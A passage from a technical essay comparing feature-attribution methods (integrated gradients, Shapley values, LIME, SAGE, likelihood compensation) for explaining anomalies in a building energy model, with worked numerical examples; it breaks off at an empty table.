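To find the common cause, Idé and Abe relate Shapley values and LIME mathematically to integrated gradients. Their "integrated gradient family" consists of integrated gradients, its average over many baselines, Shapley values and LIME. Two theorems connect these methods, and both assume that f has derivatives of every order.

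#### Shapley values and averaged integrated gradients

Shapley values equal baseline-averaged integrated gradients "up to the second order", according to the first theorem. The proof expands f around the case x as a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point using its slopes, curvatures and higher derivatives at that point.

Let dᵢ = xᵢ − bᵢ be the distance of input i from its baseline. Write fᵢ for the slope of f with respect to input i and fᵢⱼ for the second derivative with respect to inputs i and j, both at x. Start with integrated gradients and a single baseline. A point on the straight line from b to x is x − (1 − t)d, and the slope there is approximately

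fᵢ − (1 − t) Σⱼ dⱼ fᵢⱼ

Integrated gradients averages this over t from 0 to 1. The average of 1 − t is ½, so after multiplication by dᵢ the score is

IGᵢ ≈ dᵢ fᵢ − ½ Σⱼ dᵢ dⱼ fᵢⱼ

For the Shapley value, keep the same baseline and use it to fill in the absent inputs. When input i joins a coalition, it moves from bᵢ to xᵢ while the inputs that have not yet joined stay at the baseline. To second order, the prediction changes by

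dᵢ fᵢ − ½ dᵢ² fᵢᵢ − Σₖ dᵢ dₖ fᵢₖ

where k runs over the inputs that are still absent. The Shapley value averages this change over all the orders in which the inputs can join. Any other input k comes after i in exactly half of them, so each term in the last sum gets a factor of ½. The result is the same as the formula for integrated gradients. Idé and Abe obtain the ½ from an identity about binomial coefficients, but counting orders is quicker.

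Averaging both formulas over the same distribution of baselines preserves the equality:

E[dᵢ] fᵢ − ½ Σⱼ E[dᵢ dⱼ] fᵢⱼ

This holds even when the inputs are correlated, as long as the Shapley calculation fills in absent inputs from their overall distribution. Conditional Shapley values use a different distribution for each coalition, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

#### Where the equality ends

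If f contains no powers above the second, the expansion is exact and so is the equality. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), both methods give (½, ½). One more power is enough to separate them. Take

f(x) = x₁²x₂

at the same case and with the same baseline. Along the straight line both inputs equal t. The slope with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t², which averages ⅔, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁² = t², which averages ⅓. Integrated gradients therefore gives (⅔, ⅓). In the Shapley calculation the output is 0 until both inputs have joined and 1 afterwards, so whichever joins second receives the whole change. Each input is second in half of the orders, and the scores are (½, ½).

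The second-order formula is a poor approximation for this function. At (1, 1) the slopes are f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1, and the second derivatives are f₁₁ = 2, f₁₂ = 2 and f₂₂ = 0. The formula gives 2 − ½(2 + 2) = 0 for the first input and 1 − ½(2 + 0) = 0 for the second. The part that the theorem proves equal is (0, 0), so both answers come entirely from the third-order terms, where they differ.

Idé and Abe's word for this theorem, "equivalence", is therefore rather strong. A Taylor series is accurate when the distances dᵢ are small, but baselines drawn from all past records can lie far from the case. Experiments are needed to find out whether the two methods give similar scores in practice.

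Integrated gradients is the same formula as the Aumann–Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing costs among quantities that vary continuously, as Sarpong and Commey note. The ordinary Shapley calculation moves each input from its baseline to its final value in one step. If each input were instead cut into many tiny pieces, and all the pieces were added in random order, the inputs would rise almost together and the calculation would approach the straight-line path of integrated gradients. For x₁²x₂, that path gives x₁ twice as much credit as x₂.

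The theorem's equality is only approximate, so it can't prove that an exact property of one method holds for another, because the observed value might reappear in the third-order terms. Idé and Abe's conference paper nevertheless concludes that the whole family is deviation-agnostic because integrated gradients is and the other methods are related to it. The argument about added constants does imply that the observed value has no effect, and the scores for x₁²x₂ − 5 are still (⅔, ⅓) and (½, ½). That argument also covers random forests, which have well-defined Shapley values but no useful derivatives, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

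#### LIME as a limit

LIME reports slopes, whereas integrated gradients reports changes in the output. The second theorem connects the two by differentiation. Write the score as IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · Gᵢ, where Gᵢ is the average slope along the line. The product rule gives

∂IGᵢ/∂xᵢ = Gᵢ + (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂Gᵢ/∂xᵢ

As the baseline moves towards the case, the distance xᵢ − bᵢ shrinks to zero, and so does the second term. The average slope Gᵢ approaches the slope at x, which LIME estimates when its penalty is negligible and its sample points lie very close to the case.

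For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the slope with respect to x₁ is 2. The derivative of the first input's integrated gradient with respect to x₁ is about 1.33 with a baseline of (0, 0) and about 1.90 with a baseline of (0.9, 0.9). As the baseline approaches (1, 1), this derivative approaches 2, while the integrated gradient approaches zero.

Idé and Abe prove the same limit for baselines drawn from a narrow bell curve around the case. The baselines must stay fixed while x changes, and the curve may narrow only afterwards. If the curve moved with x, the averaged score would be close to zero for every x, and its derivative would also go to zero.

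LIME is therefore less closely linked to Shapley values and integrated gradients than those two are to each other. The link is between LIME's slope and the derivative of a score, so it gives no reason to expect the scores themselves to agree. In practical versions of LIME the link is even looser, because they use a penalty and a neighbourhood of nonzero width.

### Slope, increment and deviation

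LIME describes the local slope of the model, while integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up the difference between the prediction for this case and a reference prediction. The deviation is a different quantity, the gap between the prediction and the observation.

The function that Sundararajan and colleagues used against slopes, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, keeps all three apart. For a case on the flat part, at x = 2, and a baseline of 0:

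| Quantity | Observed value 0.2 | Observed value 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at x = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Increment, f(2) − f(0) | 1 | 1 |
| Deviation, f(2) − y | 0.8 | −0.8 |

On a graph of the prediction against the input, the slope is the steepness of the curve at one point, and the increment is the difference in height between two points on the curve. The deviation is the vertical distance from the curve to a point off it. Anyone who has the curve can calculate the slope and the increment before the meter produces a reading.

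Idé and Abe add that the baseline is arbitrary, so the increment generally has no direct bearing on the anomaly. A careful user can choose a baseline that makes the increment interesting. With the same hour last week as the baseline, integrated gradients would show why today's forecast is 60 kilowatts higher than last week's. If the weather accounts for most of that difference, the user may decide to check the temperature sensor. But the user would get the same scores, and so the same reason to check the sensor, if today's forecast had been perfect.

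### Impossibility theorems for complete and linear methods

A better-known negative result, easily confused with this one, also concerns complete and linear methods. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) study what a user can learn about a model's behaviour from attribution scores, for example whether a small increase in an input would raise the prediction. They treat this as a hypothesis test in which the user sees the scores and answers yes or no. They prove that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, a test based on complete and linear scores can do no better than random guessing in the worst case.

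Two models with a single input illustrate the problem. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) equal 3x up to x = ½ and 2 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both. Yet a small increase from x = 1 raises f and lowers g. A user who sees only the score must predict the same direction for both models and will be wrong about one of them, which is no better on average than tossing a coin.

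Bilodeau and colleagues show that integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values meet their conditions. They also conclude that once users have defined exactly what they want to know, querying the model repeatedly can work better than a complicated attribution method. In the example, evaluating the model at x = 1.01 would answer the question.

The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that are both complete and linear. Later authors have sometimes misreported it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients has both properties. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

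Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result, about ranking inputs by overall importance. If two inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and order every input. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. Those scores change because the model changes, whereas the deviation-agnostic property concerns a fixed model and a changing observation.

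The closest follow-up to Bilodeau and colleagues is *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases, beyond what the prediction and the user's background knowledge already imply. The paper finds that marginal Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The values at a case depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one input value with the case. A deep enough tree can keep all of these unchanged and still produce any predictions on a finite sample of other cases. The same scores become informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited. Slopes are likewise uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but they become informative if they are bounded and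 can't change too quickly.

The deviation-agnostic result is an exact equality for every model and every case, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues prove a worst-case limit for a rich class of models. It also covers LIME, which falls outside their theorem because it is not complete. Their two conditions do not imply the result, because they define "linear" more narrowly than the axiom above does. Their definition applies only to models that are sums of functions of one input each, so it does not restrict how subtracting a constant from x₁²x₂ affects the attributions.

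Background knowledge about the model also helps a user recover the model from the scores, but it doesn't help explain a gap between prediction and observation. A user who knows that the building's model is linear can divide the integrated gradients of 6 and 1 by the distances of 2 and 1 to get the exact slopes, 3 and 1. These slopes and the prediction of 7 determine f completely, but the scores are still (6, 1) whether the meter reads 10, 7 or 4.

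## When the scores do depend on the observed value

The three theorems apply when the user explains the signed difference f(x) − y, picks a baseline without looking at the observed value y, and fills in absent inputs from the same distribution regardless of y. Changing any one of these choices usually makes the scores vary with y. The running example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ at x = (2, 1), where the model predicts 7, shows that scores can vary with y and still not explain the gap well.

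### Explaining the squared error

The simplest change is to square the deviation. Idé and Abe describe their task as attributing a high anomaly score to the inputs. With Gaussian errors, that score grows with the squared deviation. Their theorems, however, concern the deviation itself and do not extend to its square. Expanding the square shows why:

(f(x) − y)² = f(x)² − 2y f(x) + y²

The last term is a constant and drops out as before. In the middle term y multiplies the prediction, so it stays. For any method A that satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom, the score of input i is therefore

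Aᵢ(f²) − 2y Aᵢ(f)

When the meter reading rises by one unit, each input's score changes by −2 times its ordinary score for the prediction. The reading therefore changes the scores only in the proportions in which the method already divides the prediction.

The local slope, which LIME estimates when its penalty is negligible, is 2(f(x) − y) times the slope of f, or 2(7 − y)(3, 1) in the example. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (7 − 2y)(6, 1). For marginal Shapley values, the four coalitions have these average squared errors:

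- no inputs known: 10 + y²
- temperature known: (6 − y)² + 1
- humidity known: (1 − y)² + 9
- both known: (7 − y)²

The added 10, 1 and 9 are the variances the absent inputs contribute to the prediction. The resulting scores are 33 − 12y for temperature and 6 − 2y for humidity.

| Scores for (temperature, humidity) | y = 10 | y = 7 | y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local slope | (−18, −6) | (0, 0) | (18, 6) |
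| Integrated gradients | (−78, −13) | (−42, −7) | (−6, −1) |
| Marginal Shapley values | (−87, −14) | (−51, −8) | (−15, −2) |

The local slope works best, since it is zero when the prediction is perfect and changes sign with the deviation. But it equals the ordinary LIME slope multiplied by twice the deviation, so temperature always gets three times the score of humidity.

The other two rows are harder to read. At y = 7 there is no error to explain, yet integrated gradients gives −42 and −7. These scores add up to the squared error for this hour minus the squared error at the baseline, which is 0 − 49. A negative score means that the input's actual value brings the prediction closer to the reading than its baseline value would. At y = 10, the score of −78 means that taking the heat into account removed most of the error, but a user who looks for the longest bar in the chart would blame the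 heat for the error.

The scores can also be zero when there is a gap. If the meter reads 3.5, the model's prediction is 3.5 too high for this hour and 3.5 too low at the baseline. The squared errors are equal, and integrated gradients gives (0, 0).

Absolute error brings back part of the original problem. With the same baseline, the prediction rises from 0 to 7 along the path. If the reading is 7 or more, each unit of that rise reduces the error by one unit, so integrated gradients gives (−6, −1) whether the reading is 7, 10 or 100.

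### Loss attribution for monitoring a model

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, were already dividing a model's loss, a measure of its error, among its inputs before Idé and colleagues first objected to LIME and Shapley values in 2021. They did this to monitor models after deployment. Their program, TreeExplainer, computes Shapley values for models built from decision trees. A loss is a nonlinear function of the prediction, and they found no simple way to convert the prediction's scores exactly into scores for the loss. They therefore wrote a separate algorithm that compares the case being explained with each of a set of background cases (200 in their experiments) and averages the results. The algorithm assumes independent inputs. It also needs a sample of typical cases, so a user in the doubly black-box setting could not run it.

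Lundberg and colleagues tested the method on records of 147,000 procedures from two hospitals. Their model predicted how long a patient would spend in the operating room from 2,185 inputs, such as diagnosis codes, the type of procedure and the location. They trained the model on the first year of data and simulated deployment by running it on the next three years. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a typical programming error.

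The swap was not visible in the model's overall squared error, because those two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. But the loss score of the input for room 6 turned positive when the swap began. It had been negative before, which means that the input had been improving the predictions.

Using the same kind of plot, the researchers also found two problems that nobody had planted. The loss score for general anaesthesia rose sharply for a short time because a broken link in one hospital's record system had left the anaesthesia field blank. The other problem developed slowly. An input marking atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, improved the model's predictions at first but made them worse by the end of the period. New catheters and specialised staff had made the procedure shorter, so what the model had learned about it was out of date. A comparison of early and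 late ablations gave a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

These results are good evidence that loss attribution can find a faulty or outdated input across many cases. The offset that makes single scores hard to read matters little here, because the user compares scores from before and after the change, and the offset is present in both. A building owner with one bad hour cannot make this comparison. Lundberg and colleagues compared their plots only with the overall error. Tracking the average error for each room separately might have exposed the swap just as well.

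The ablation problem arose because the model's inputs included neither the catheters nor the staffing. The loss score could still show which group of procedures had changed, and people at the hospital then worked out why.

#### SAGE

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE, a version for whole datasets. The value of a coalition is how much knowing its inputs reduces the expected loss, compared with always predicting the average. An input's SAGE value is its Shapley value in this game. It equals the average of the input's loss scores for individual cases, but estimating it directly took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations in the paper's experiments.

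The SAGE paper tested whether the method could find a wrongly encoded input in marketing data from a Portuguese bank. It shifted the month by one in one test set and converted call length from minutes to seconds or hours in two others. The model became less accurate on all three, and each time the SAGE value of the altered input differed clearly from its value on unaltered data. *iSAGE* (2023) extends the method to data streams, where the values have to be updated as new cases arrive.

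SAGE counts a reduction in loss as positive, and it averages the predictions over absent inputs before computing the loss. For a single hour in the running example, temperature therefore scores 12y − 42 and humidity scores 2y − 7, which are the integrated gradients of the squared error with the sign reversed. At y = 7 the scores are 42 and 7. These are sensible measures of how much each input helped the model predict this hour, but they would be a poor explanation of what went wrong.

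#### The average error as the reference

*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) describes an alternative in which the observed value is a player alongside the inputs. The scores then add up to the loss for this case minus the average loss over all cases, which is closer to what the user of an anomaly detector wants to know.

Suppose the meter readings scatter around the model's prediction with variance 1, so the average squared error is 1. Suppose also that all absent values, including an absent reading, come from the same randomly chosen past hour. The scores are then:

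| Observed value | Temperature | Humidity | Observed value's own score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −18 | −3 | 29 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 18 | 3 | −13 | 8 |

Including y as a player in the game for f(x) − y did not change the scores of temperature and humidity. Here it does, because squaring makes y interact with the inputs. Temperature now scores 6(7 − y) and humidity scores 7 − y, so both scores are zero when the prediction is perfect. Otherwise their ratio is still 6 to 1, the same as in the scores for the prediction itself.

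### A baseline that the model maps to the observed value

Integrated gradients divides up f(x) − f(b). If the user picks a baseline b for which the model predicts the observed value y, this difference is the deviation, f(x) − y.

For y = 10, one such baseline is (2.9, 1.3), because 3 · 2.9 + 1.3 = 10. The scores are 3 · (2 − 2.9) = −2.7 for temperature and 1 · (1 − 1.3) = −0.3 for humidity, which add up to the deviation of −3. For y = 4, the baseline (1.1, 0.7) gives 2.7 and 0.3. For y = 7, the case itself can be the baseline, and both scores are zero. The squared error is divided in the same proportions. At y = 10, the scores are 8.1 and 0.9, which add up to 9.

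This does not contradict the theorem. For any given baseline, subtracting the observed value y from f still leaves the scores unchanged. The scores depend on y here because the user moves the baseline whenever y changes. Idé and Abe rule this out by requiring the baseline to come from prior knowledge.

The difficulty is that infinitely many baselines satisfy the condition. Each of these gives a prediction of 10:

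| Baseline | Temperature's score | Humidity's score |
|---|---|---|
| (2.9, 1.3) | −2.7 | −0.3 |
| (3, 1) | −3 | 0 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | −3 |
| (5, −5) | −9 | 6 |

Each row adds up to −3, but the user can blame either input entirely by choosing the right row. The user therefore needs to justify the choice of baseline. The first row's baseline, (2.9, 1.3), can be justified as the closest of all such baselines to the actual hour.

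However, closeness depends on the units of the inputs. For a linear model, the closest baseline divides the deviation in proportion to the squared slopes, here 9 to 1. If the user recorded humidity in units ten times as large, its slope would be 10 instead of 1, and the division would become 9 to 100. Scaling each input by its standard deviation removes this dependence on units, but it is still a choice about how readily each input can change. The 9-to-1 division is also the same for every hour, whatever the weather and the reading.

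Sometimes there is no suitable baseline. A standard random forest predicts averages of values from its training data, so it can never predict a consumption higher than the highest one it was trained on. If the meter reading is above that maximum, no combination of inputs will make the model predict it. Likelihood compensation is less strict because it does not require an exact match.

### Conditional Shapley values that use the observed value

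High consumption suggests a hot hour, so a meter reading carries information about the weather. Marginal Shapley values don't use this information and fill in an absent temperature from all past hours. A user could instead fill it in from hours with a similar reading.

A simpler model makes the calculation easy to follow. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the observed value be y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. Given the reading, the expected prediction for each coalition is:

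- no inputs known: 2y/3, because two of the three equally variable parts of y belong to the prediction
- x₁ known: x₁ + (y − x₁)/2, because the remainder y − x₁ is made up of x₂ and noise in equal measure
- x₂ known: x₂ + (y − x₂)/2, for the same reason
- both known: x₁ + x₂

Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can join gives x₁ the score

x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)/4 − y/3

and x₂ the same expression with the inputs exchanged. Subtracting y from the prediction first would change nothing, because y would again cancel in every difference between coalitions. The observed value enters only through the way the method fills in absent inputs.

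For x = (2, 1), where the prediction is 3, the scores are (1.75, 1.25) at y = 0, (0.75, 0.25) at y = 3 and (−0.25, −0.75) at y = 6. The scores change with the reading y, but they add up to f(x) − 2y/3, not to the deviation. A reading of 3 is above average and is probably partly due to noise, so someone who saw only the reading would expect a prediction of 2. The scores at y = 3 explain why the prediction is 1 higher than that, even though the prediction matches the reading exactly.

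The method can also give a nonzero score to an input that the model ignores. If the model were f = x₁ while the readings still followed x₁ + x₂ + noise, x₂ would get a score of y/12 − x₂/4.

#### What the theorem on Shapley values covers

The theorem that Idé and Abe prove for marginal Shapley values does not extend to Shapley values that condition on the observed value y. Their proof replaces the average of f − y, given the known inputs and y, with the average of f given the known inputs alone, minus y. This step is valid only if y does not affect how the method fills in the absent inputs.

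The usual conditional Shapley values are deviation-agnostic too. They fill in absent inputs according to the known ones, for example drawing a plausible humidity for a hot hour, but they don't use the observed value y. The value of each coalition is E[f(X) | x_S] − y, and y cancels as before. The scores depend on y only if the expectation is also conditioned on y.

#### Marginal or conditional?

Researchers have debated the two versions for reasons unrelated to observed values, but their arguments also bear on whether to condition on y.

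Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, distinguish three ways to fill in absent inputs: using a single baseline, averaging over randomly drawn baselines (the marginal version), and using conditional expectations. They object that the conditional version can credit inputs the model never uses. Suppose f = x₂² and the case to explain is (5, 5), while nearly all other cases are (1, 1) or (1, 2), equally often. The prediction is 25 and the average is about 2.5. Because no other case contains a 5, either input alone identifies this one, so whichever is added first receives the whole difference of about 22.5. Averaged over both orders, each input receives about 11.25, even though the model ignores x₁.

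The same thing happens whenever every input value in a case is unique in the data, which is common for continuous measurements. All inputs then get equal scores, whatever the model. Sundararajan and Najmi also found non-zero scores for unused inputs in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model was fitted to data on 442 patients and ignored seven of its ten inputs. Treating similar values as equal makes the scores less erratic, but the results depend on how similar the values have to be.

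Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version with a causal argument. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers given to a program. To find an input's effect on the output, one sets that number by hand and lets the others vary as they usually do. Setting the temperature in the program to 35 degrees does not make the air more humid, so when humidity is left out, its values should come from its overall distribution. In their example, f = x₁ and the two inputs are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, with probability ½ each. At (1, 1), the conditional version gives the unused x₂ a score of ¼, and the marginal version gives it zero.

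Supporters of the conditional version reply that the marginal version creates impossible cases. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, warns that a model's output for combinations never seen in training has little practical relevance, and that marginal values can mislead when inputs are highly dependent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds that the marginal version puts too much emphasis on the model's algebra and too little on the statistical structure of the data. Idé and Abe cite a 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, on the risk of misleading scores when the two distributions differ. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses known causal relations between the inputs so that a score can include an input's indirect effects through other inputs.

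Software often differs from the definition it implements. SAGE, for example, has a conditional definition, but the program draws absent inputs from their marginal distribution. Covert and colleagues would like to see this approximation replaced. They accept that an unused input can have a non-zero SAGE value and consider this desirable in some cases. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats the same behaviour as a defect. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the conditional version has become the standard in this field, but its users have to estimate the distributions, which are usually unknown.

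The causal argument is convincing if the aim is to explain what the program did. The meter reading is not an input to the program, so an explanation of the program's behaviour should not depend on it, and being deviation-agnostic is an advantage. Someone who conditions on y is asking how weather and consumption are related in the world. For that purpose, it can be right to give credit to an input that the model doesn't use, since omitting that input may be the model's flaw. But conditioning on y requires the joint distribution of inputs and readings, which a user without training data doesn't have.

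That distribution is especially hard to estimate for anomalies. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, point out that a distribution learned from normal data is unreliable for cases outside it. When an hour has a highly unusual reading, there are few similar hours from which to estimate the distribution.

### Explaining a detector's own score

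Some anomaly detectors don't separate inputs from an observed value. They take all the measurements together, including the meter reading, and return one number for how unusual the combination is. The definition of deviation-agnostic then doesn't apply, as with the autoencoder in the warranty study. Integrated gradients and Shapley values computed for this number generally depend on the reading.

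#### The nearest normal case as a baseline

Idé and Abe mention Sipple's *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020) as an application of integrated gradients to anomalies, but their theorem does not cover what that paper explains. Sipple trained a classifier to tell real measurements from points scattered at random over a slightly larger range. Its output is close to 1 for normal cases and close to 0 for anomalies. Integrated gradients then divides the difference between the case and a baseline, which is the closest training case that the classifier confidently classifies as normal.

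This baseline depends on all the measurements, including any that a regression model would treat as the observed value. It also suits equipment with several normal states. If a thermostat in energy-saving mode reports strange values, the technician will want to know how they differ from normal values in that mode, and comparing them with values from the daytime comfort mode would be confusing. The baseline's own values also show what the technician should have expected to see.

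The division of blame under such a method depends heavily on scaling. In the running example, suppose a case counts as normal when the prediction and the reading agree. For the measurements (2, 1, 10), the deviation from the nearest normal point is split between temperature, humidity and the reading in the ratio 9 to 1 to 1, so the reading gets about 9% of the blame. Sipple normalises all measurements first. With noise of variance 1, the readings have a variance of 11, so the ratio after normalisation is 9 to 1 to 11 and the reading's share rises to 52%.

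Sipple illustrated the attributions on artificial data with 16 measurements. The scores added up to almost 0 for a normal case and almost 1 for an anomalous one, where three measurements accounted for most of the total. Google also used the system to monitor more than 15,000 devices in 145 office buildings, where over 44% of the anomalies it reported for individual devices led to a call to technical support. That figure gives some information about the detector, but it doesn't show whether the attributions pointed technicians to the right measurement.

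#### Shapley values that minimise the anomaly score

Takeishi and Kawahara wanted a coalition's value to measure how anomalous its members are on their own. They keep the coalition's measurements fixed and adjust the others, within a neighbourhood of the case, to minimise the anomaly score. The lowest score they reach is the coalition's value.

The squared deviation at (2, 1, 10) is 9 and serves as the anomaly score. If the neighbourhood is large, adjusting any single measurement can make the prediction and the reading agree. Every coalition except the full one therefore has a value of 0, and the temperature, the humidity and the reading each get a score of 3. If no measurement may move by more than 1, only the temperature can produce agreement when adjusted alone. Its score rises to 4.67, and the other two fall to 2.17 each. Choosing the size of the neighbourhood therefore involves judging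 which corrections are plausible. In their practical version, Takeishi and Kawahara replace the fixed limit with a penalty on distance. They also approximate most of the minimisations, whose number would otherwise double with each additional measurement.

They contrast their approach with the warranty study by Antwarg and colleagues. They describe that study as applying SHAP to anomaly scores with fixed reference values, but it uses SHAP to explain the reconstructed values.

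Takeishi and Kawahara tested their method by altering one measurement in each of many normal cases and checking how highly each attribution method ranked it. They used six datasets with between 6 and 274 measurements and four types of anomaly score. They measured performance by the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the altered measurement always comes first and ½ if it always comes second. Across the 24 combinations of dataset and anomaly score, the median was 0.76 for their method and 0.69 for integrated gradients with the average training case as the baseline. Kernel SHAP scored 0.36 with eight cluster centres from the training data as references, and 0.72 with the eight training cases nearest to the anomaly. Choosing references close to the case therefore improved the result more than switching to the new method did.

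A test on real anomalies was less favourable. Nobody knew which measurements were responsible, so Takeishi and Kawahara used the explanations of a separately trained classifier instead. Only three datasets had enough suitable cases. Their method had a median of 0.66, level with a much simpler one that ranks measurements by how far each has to move to make the whole case look normal. On the Musk dataset, the simpler method scored about 0.64 and theirs at most 0.14, and they could not determine why. They describe the simpler method as conceptually similar to likelihood compensation.

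## Methods that start from the observed value

Likelihood compensation (LC) keeps the observed value fixed and corrects the inputs until the model's prediction fits it. On a graph of the prediction against one input, the deviation is the vertical distance from the observed point to the curve, and LC measures the horizontal distance. The earlier example function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the prediction at x = 2 is 1. If the observed value there is 0.2, the correction is −1.8, because the curve reaches 0.2 at x = 0.2. If the observed value is 1.8, no correction works, because the curve never rises above 1.

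A model with several inputs usually allows many corrections that fit equally well. LC therefore also needs a rule for choosing among them, and much of the answer depends on that rule.

### Likelihood compensation

Write d for the corrections, with d₁ for the temperature and d₂ for the humidity. Idé and colleagues choose the d that minimises

(y − f(x + d))² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) Σᵢ dᵢ² + ν Σᵢ |dᵢ|

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the reading at the corrected inputs, assuming Gaussian errors and omitting the constant. The other two terms keep the corrections small. The l2 penalty, with strength λ, applies to their squares. The l1 penalty, with strength ν, applies to their absolute values and sets weak corrections to exactly zero, as in the lasso.

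Idé and colleagues use both the l1 and l2 penalties because the l1 penalty alone (the lasso) tends to select one of several correlated inputs at random. If the two temperature sensors from the discussion of LIME each have a slope of 1.5, corrections of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all raise the prediction by 3 and have the same l1 penalty. The l2 penalty is lowest for (1, 1), which splits the correction equally between the sensors.

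In the 2021 paper, the two penalties come from a prior distribution for d, which describes how plausible each correction is before anyone reads the meter. A user can choose a prior that rules out impossible inputs, such as a humidity above 100 per cent. The standard penalties do not rule out such inputs. They also ignore which input values occur together, so x + d may describe weather that has never occurred at the building.

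The paper recasts LIME in the same form as LC. LIME finds the slopes that make the model's own output likely, whereas LC finds the corrections that make the meter reading likely.

#### Estimating the variance

The variance σ² determines how much of a gap LC leaves to chance. Idé and colleagues estimate it from other test cases:

σ²(x) = Σₙ wₙ (yₙ − f(xₙ))² / Σₙ wₙ

The sum leaves out the case under examination, and the weight wₙ is larger for cases with similar inputs. If there are too few test cases, the user has to set σ² from prior knowledge.

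In the 2021 version, very dissimilar cases get almost no weight. In the companion paper, Idé and Abe add a constant of about 5 or more to a similarity term that can't exceed 1, because a variance that changes a lot from case to case makes the cases harder to compare. With a constant of 5, the most similar case gets at most 20% more weight than the least similar one, so the estimate is close to a plain average.

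That average can include other anomalies. Suppose the mean squared deviation is 1 in ordinary hours and 36 in the 24 hours of a holiday. In a 720-hour month, the plain average for each holiday hour rises from 1 to about 2.1 because it includes the other 23 holiday hours. This makes the holiday look less unusual than it should, and the corrections shrink when the penalties are strong enough to matter.

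#### Searching for the correction

Idé and colleagues can't solve for d directly, since they have no formula for f. They use a proximal gradient method, which alternates between a step along the slope and a step that applies the l1 penalty:

1. Start with d close to zero.
2. Estimate the slopes of f at x + d.
3. Compute φ = (1 − κλ) d + κ · (y − f(x + d))/σ² · slopes, where κ is the step size.
4. Move each φᵢ towards zero by κν, or set it to zero if it is already closer than that. The result is the new d.
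5. Return to step 2 until d stops changing.

In the running example, let y = 10 and σ² = 1, with negligible penalties and κ = 0.1. The first round gives 0.1 · 3 · (3, 1) = (0.9, 0.3). The prediction at the corrected inputs is 10, so the search ends. It rarely ends this quickly, and does so here only because the step size happens to be exactly right for these slopes.

For step 2, the 2021 version draws 1,000 random points around x + d and fits a linear regression. This is LIME with almost no penalty, so LC uses LIME's slopes but recomputes them at each point the search reaches. The companion paper changes one input at a time by a random amount, divides the change in the prediction by that amount, and averages the results of 10 such changes for each input. A model with 12 inputs then needs 121 queries per round. Idé and Abe find the two estimates about equally accurate and prefer the second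 because a computer can process it in bulk.

Fairly large random changes also keep the search from stalling where the model is flat. At x = 2 on the curve above, a change of −1.5 reaches the rising part and indicates the direction in which to search.

Ignoring the effect of the penalties, the search stops when either the remaining gap or the estimated slope is zero. In the second case, it has reached a local peak or trough without closing the gap. Users should therefore compare f(x + d) with y before they interpret the scores.

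#### Reading the scores

A positive score means that a higher value of the input would fit the reading better. At y = 10, the building used as much electricity as the model predicts for an hour 0.9 standard deviations hotter and 0.3 standard deviations more humid than the one recorded. The scores don't establish the cause. The thermometer may be wrong, or something that isn't among the model's inputs may have had the same effect as heat.

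Each score is in the units of its input, so the scores don't add up to the deviation. Idé and colleagues recommend rescaling every input to mean 0 and variance 1 before the search and converting the corrections back afterwards. This makes the penalties comparable across inputs with different units, such as degrees of temperature and percentage points of humidity, but it requires a reasonable number of test cases.

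The size of a correction is harder to interpret than its sign. Within one model, inputs with steeper slopes receive larger corrections, but a model that is steeper overall needs smaller corrections to close the same gap. If f were 6x₁ + 2x₂ and the gap were still 3, all corrections would be half as large, because the same change in the inputs would have twice the effect. A small score can therefore mean that an input is unimportant or that the whole model is very sensitive.

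LC can also explain a group of cases, such as the 24 hours of a day, with a single d. It averages the squared errors, each divided by its own variance, and leaves the penalties unchanged. Opposite errors then cancel. If the same weather produces a reading of 10 in one hour and 4 in the next, the best shared correction is zero for both inputs, although each hour is anomalous.

### What the observed value adds

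For a linear model with slopes w, and without the l1 penalty, the minimum has a simple formula:

d = w · (y − f(x)) / (λσ² + Σⱼ wⱼ²)

In the example the sum of squared slopes is 9 + 1 = 10. With a vanishing l2 penalty, the corrections are:

| Observed value | LIME's slopes | Correction | Prediction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
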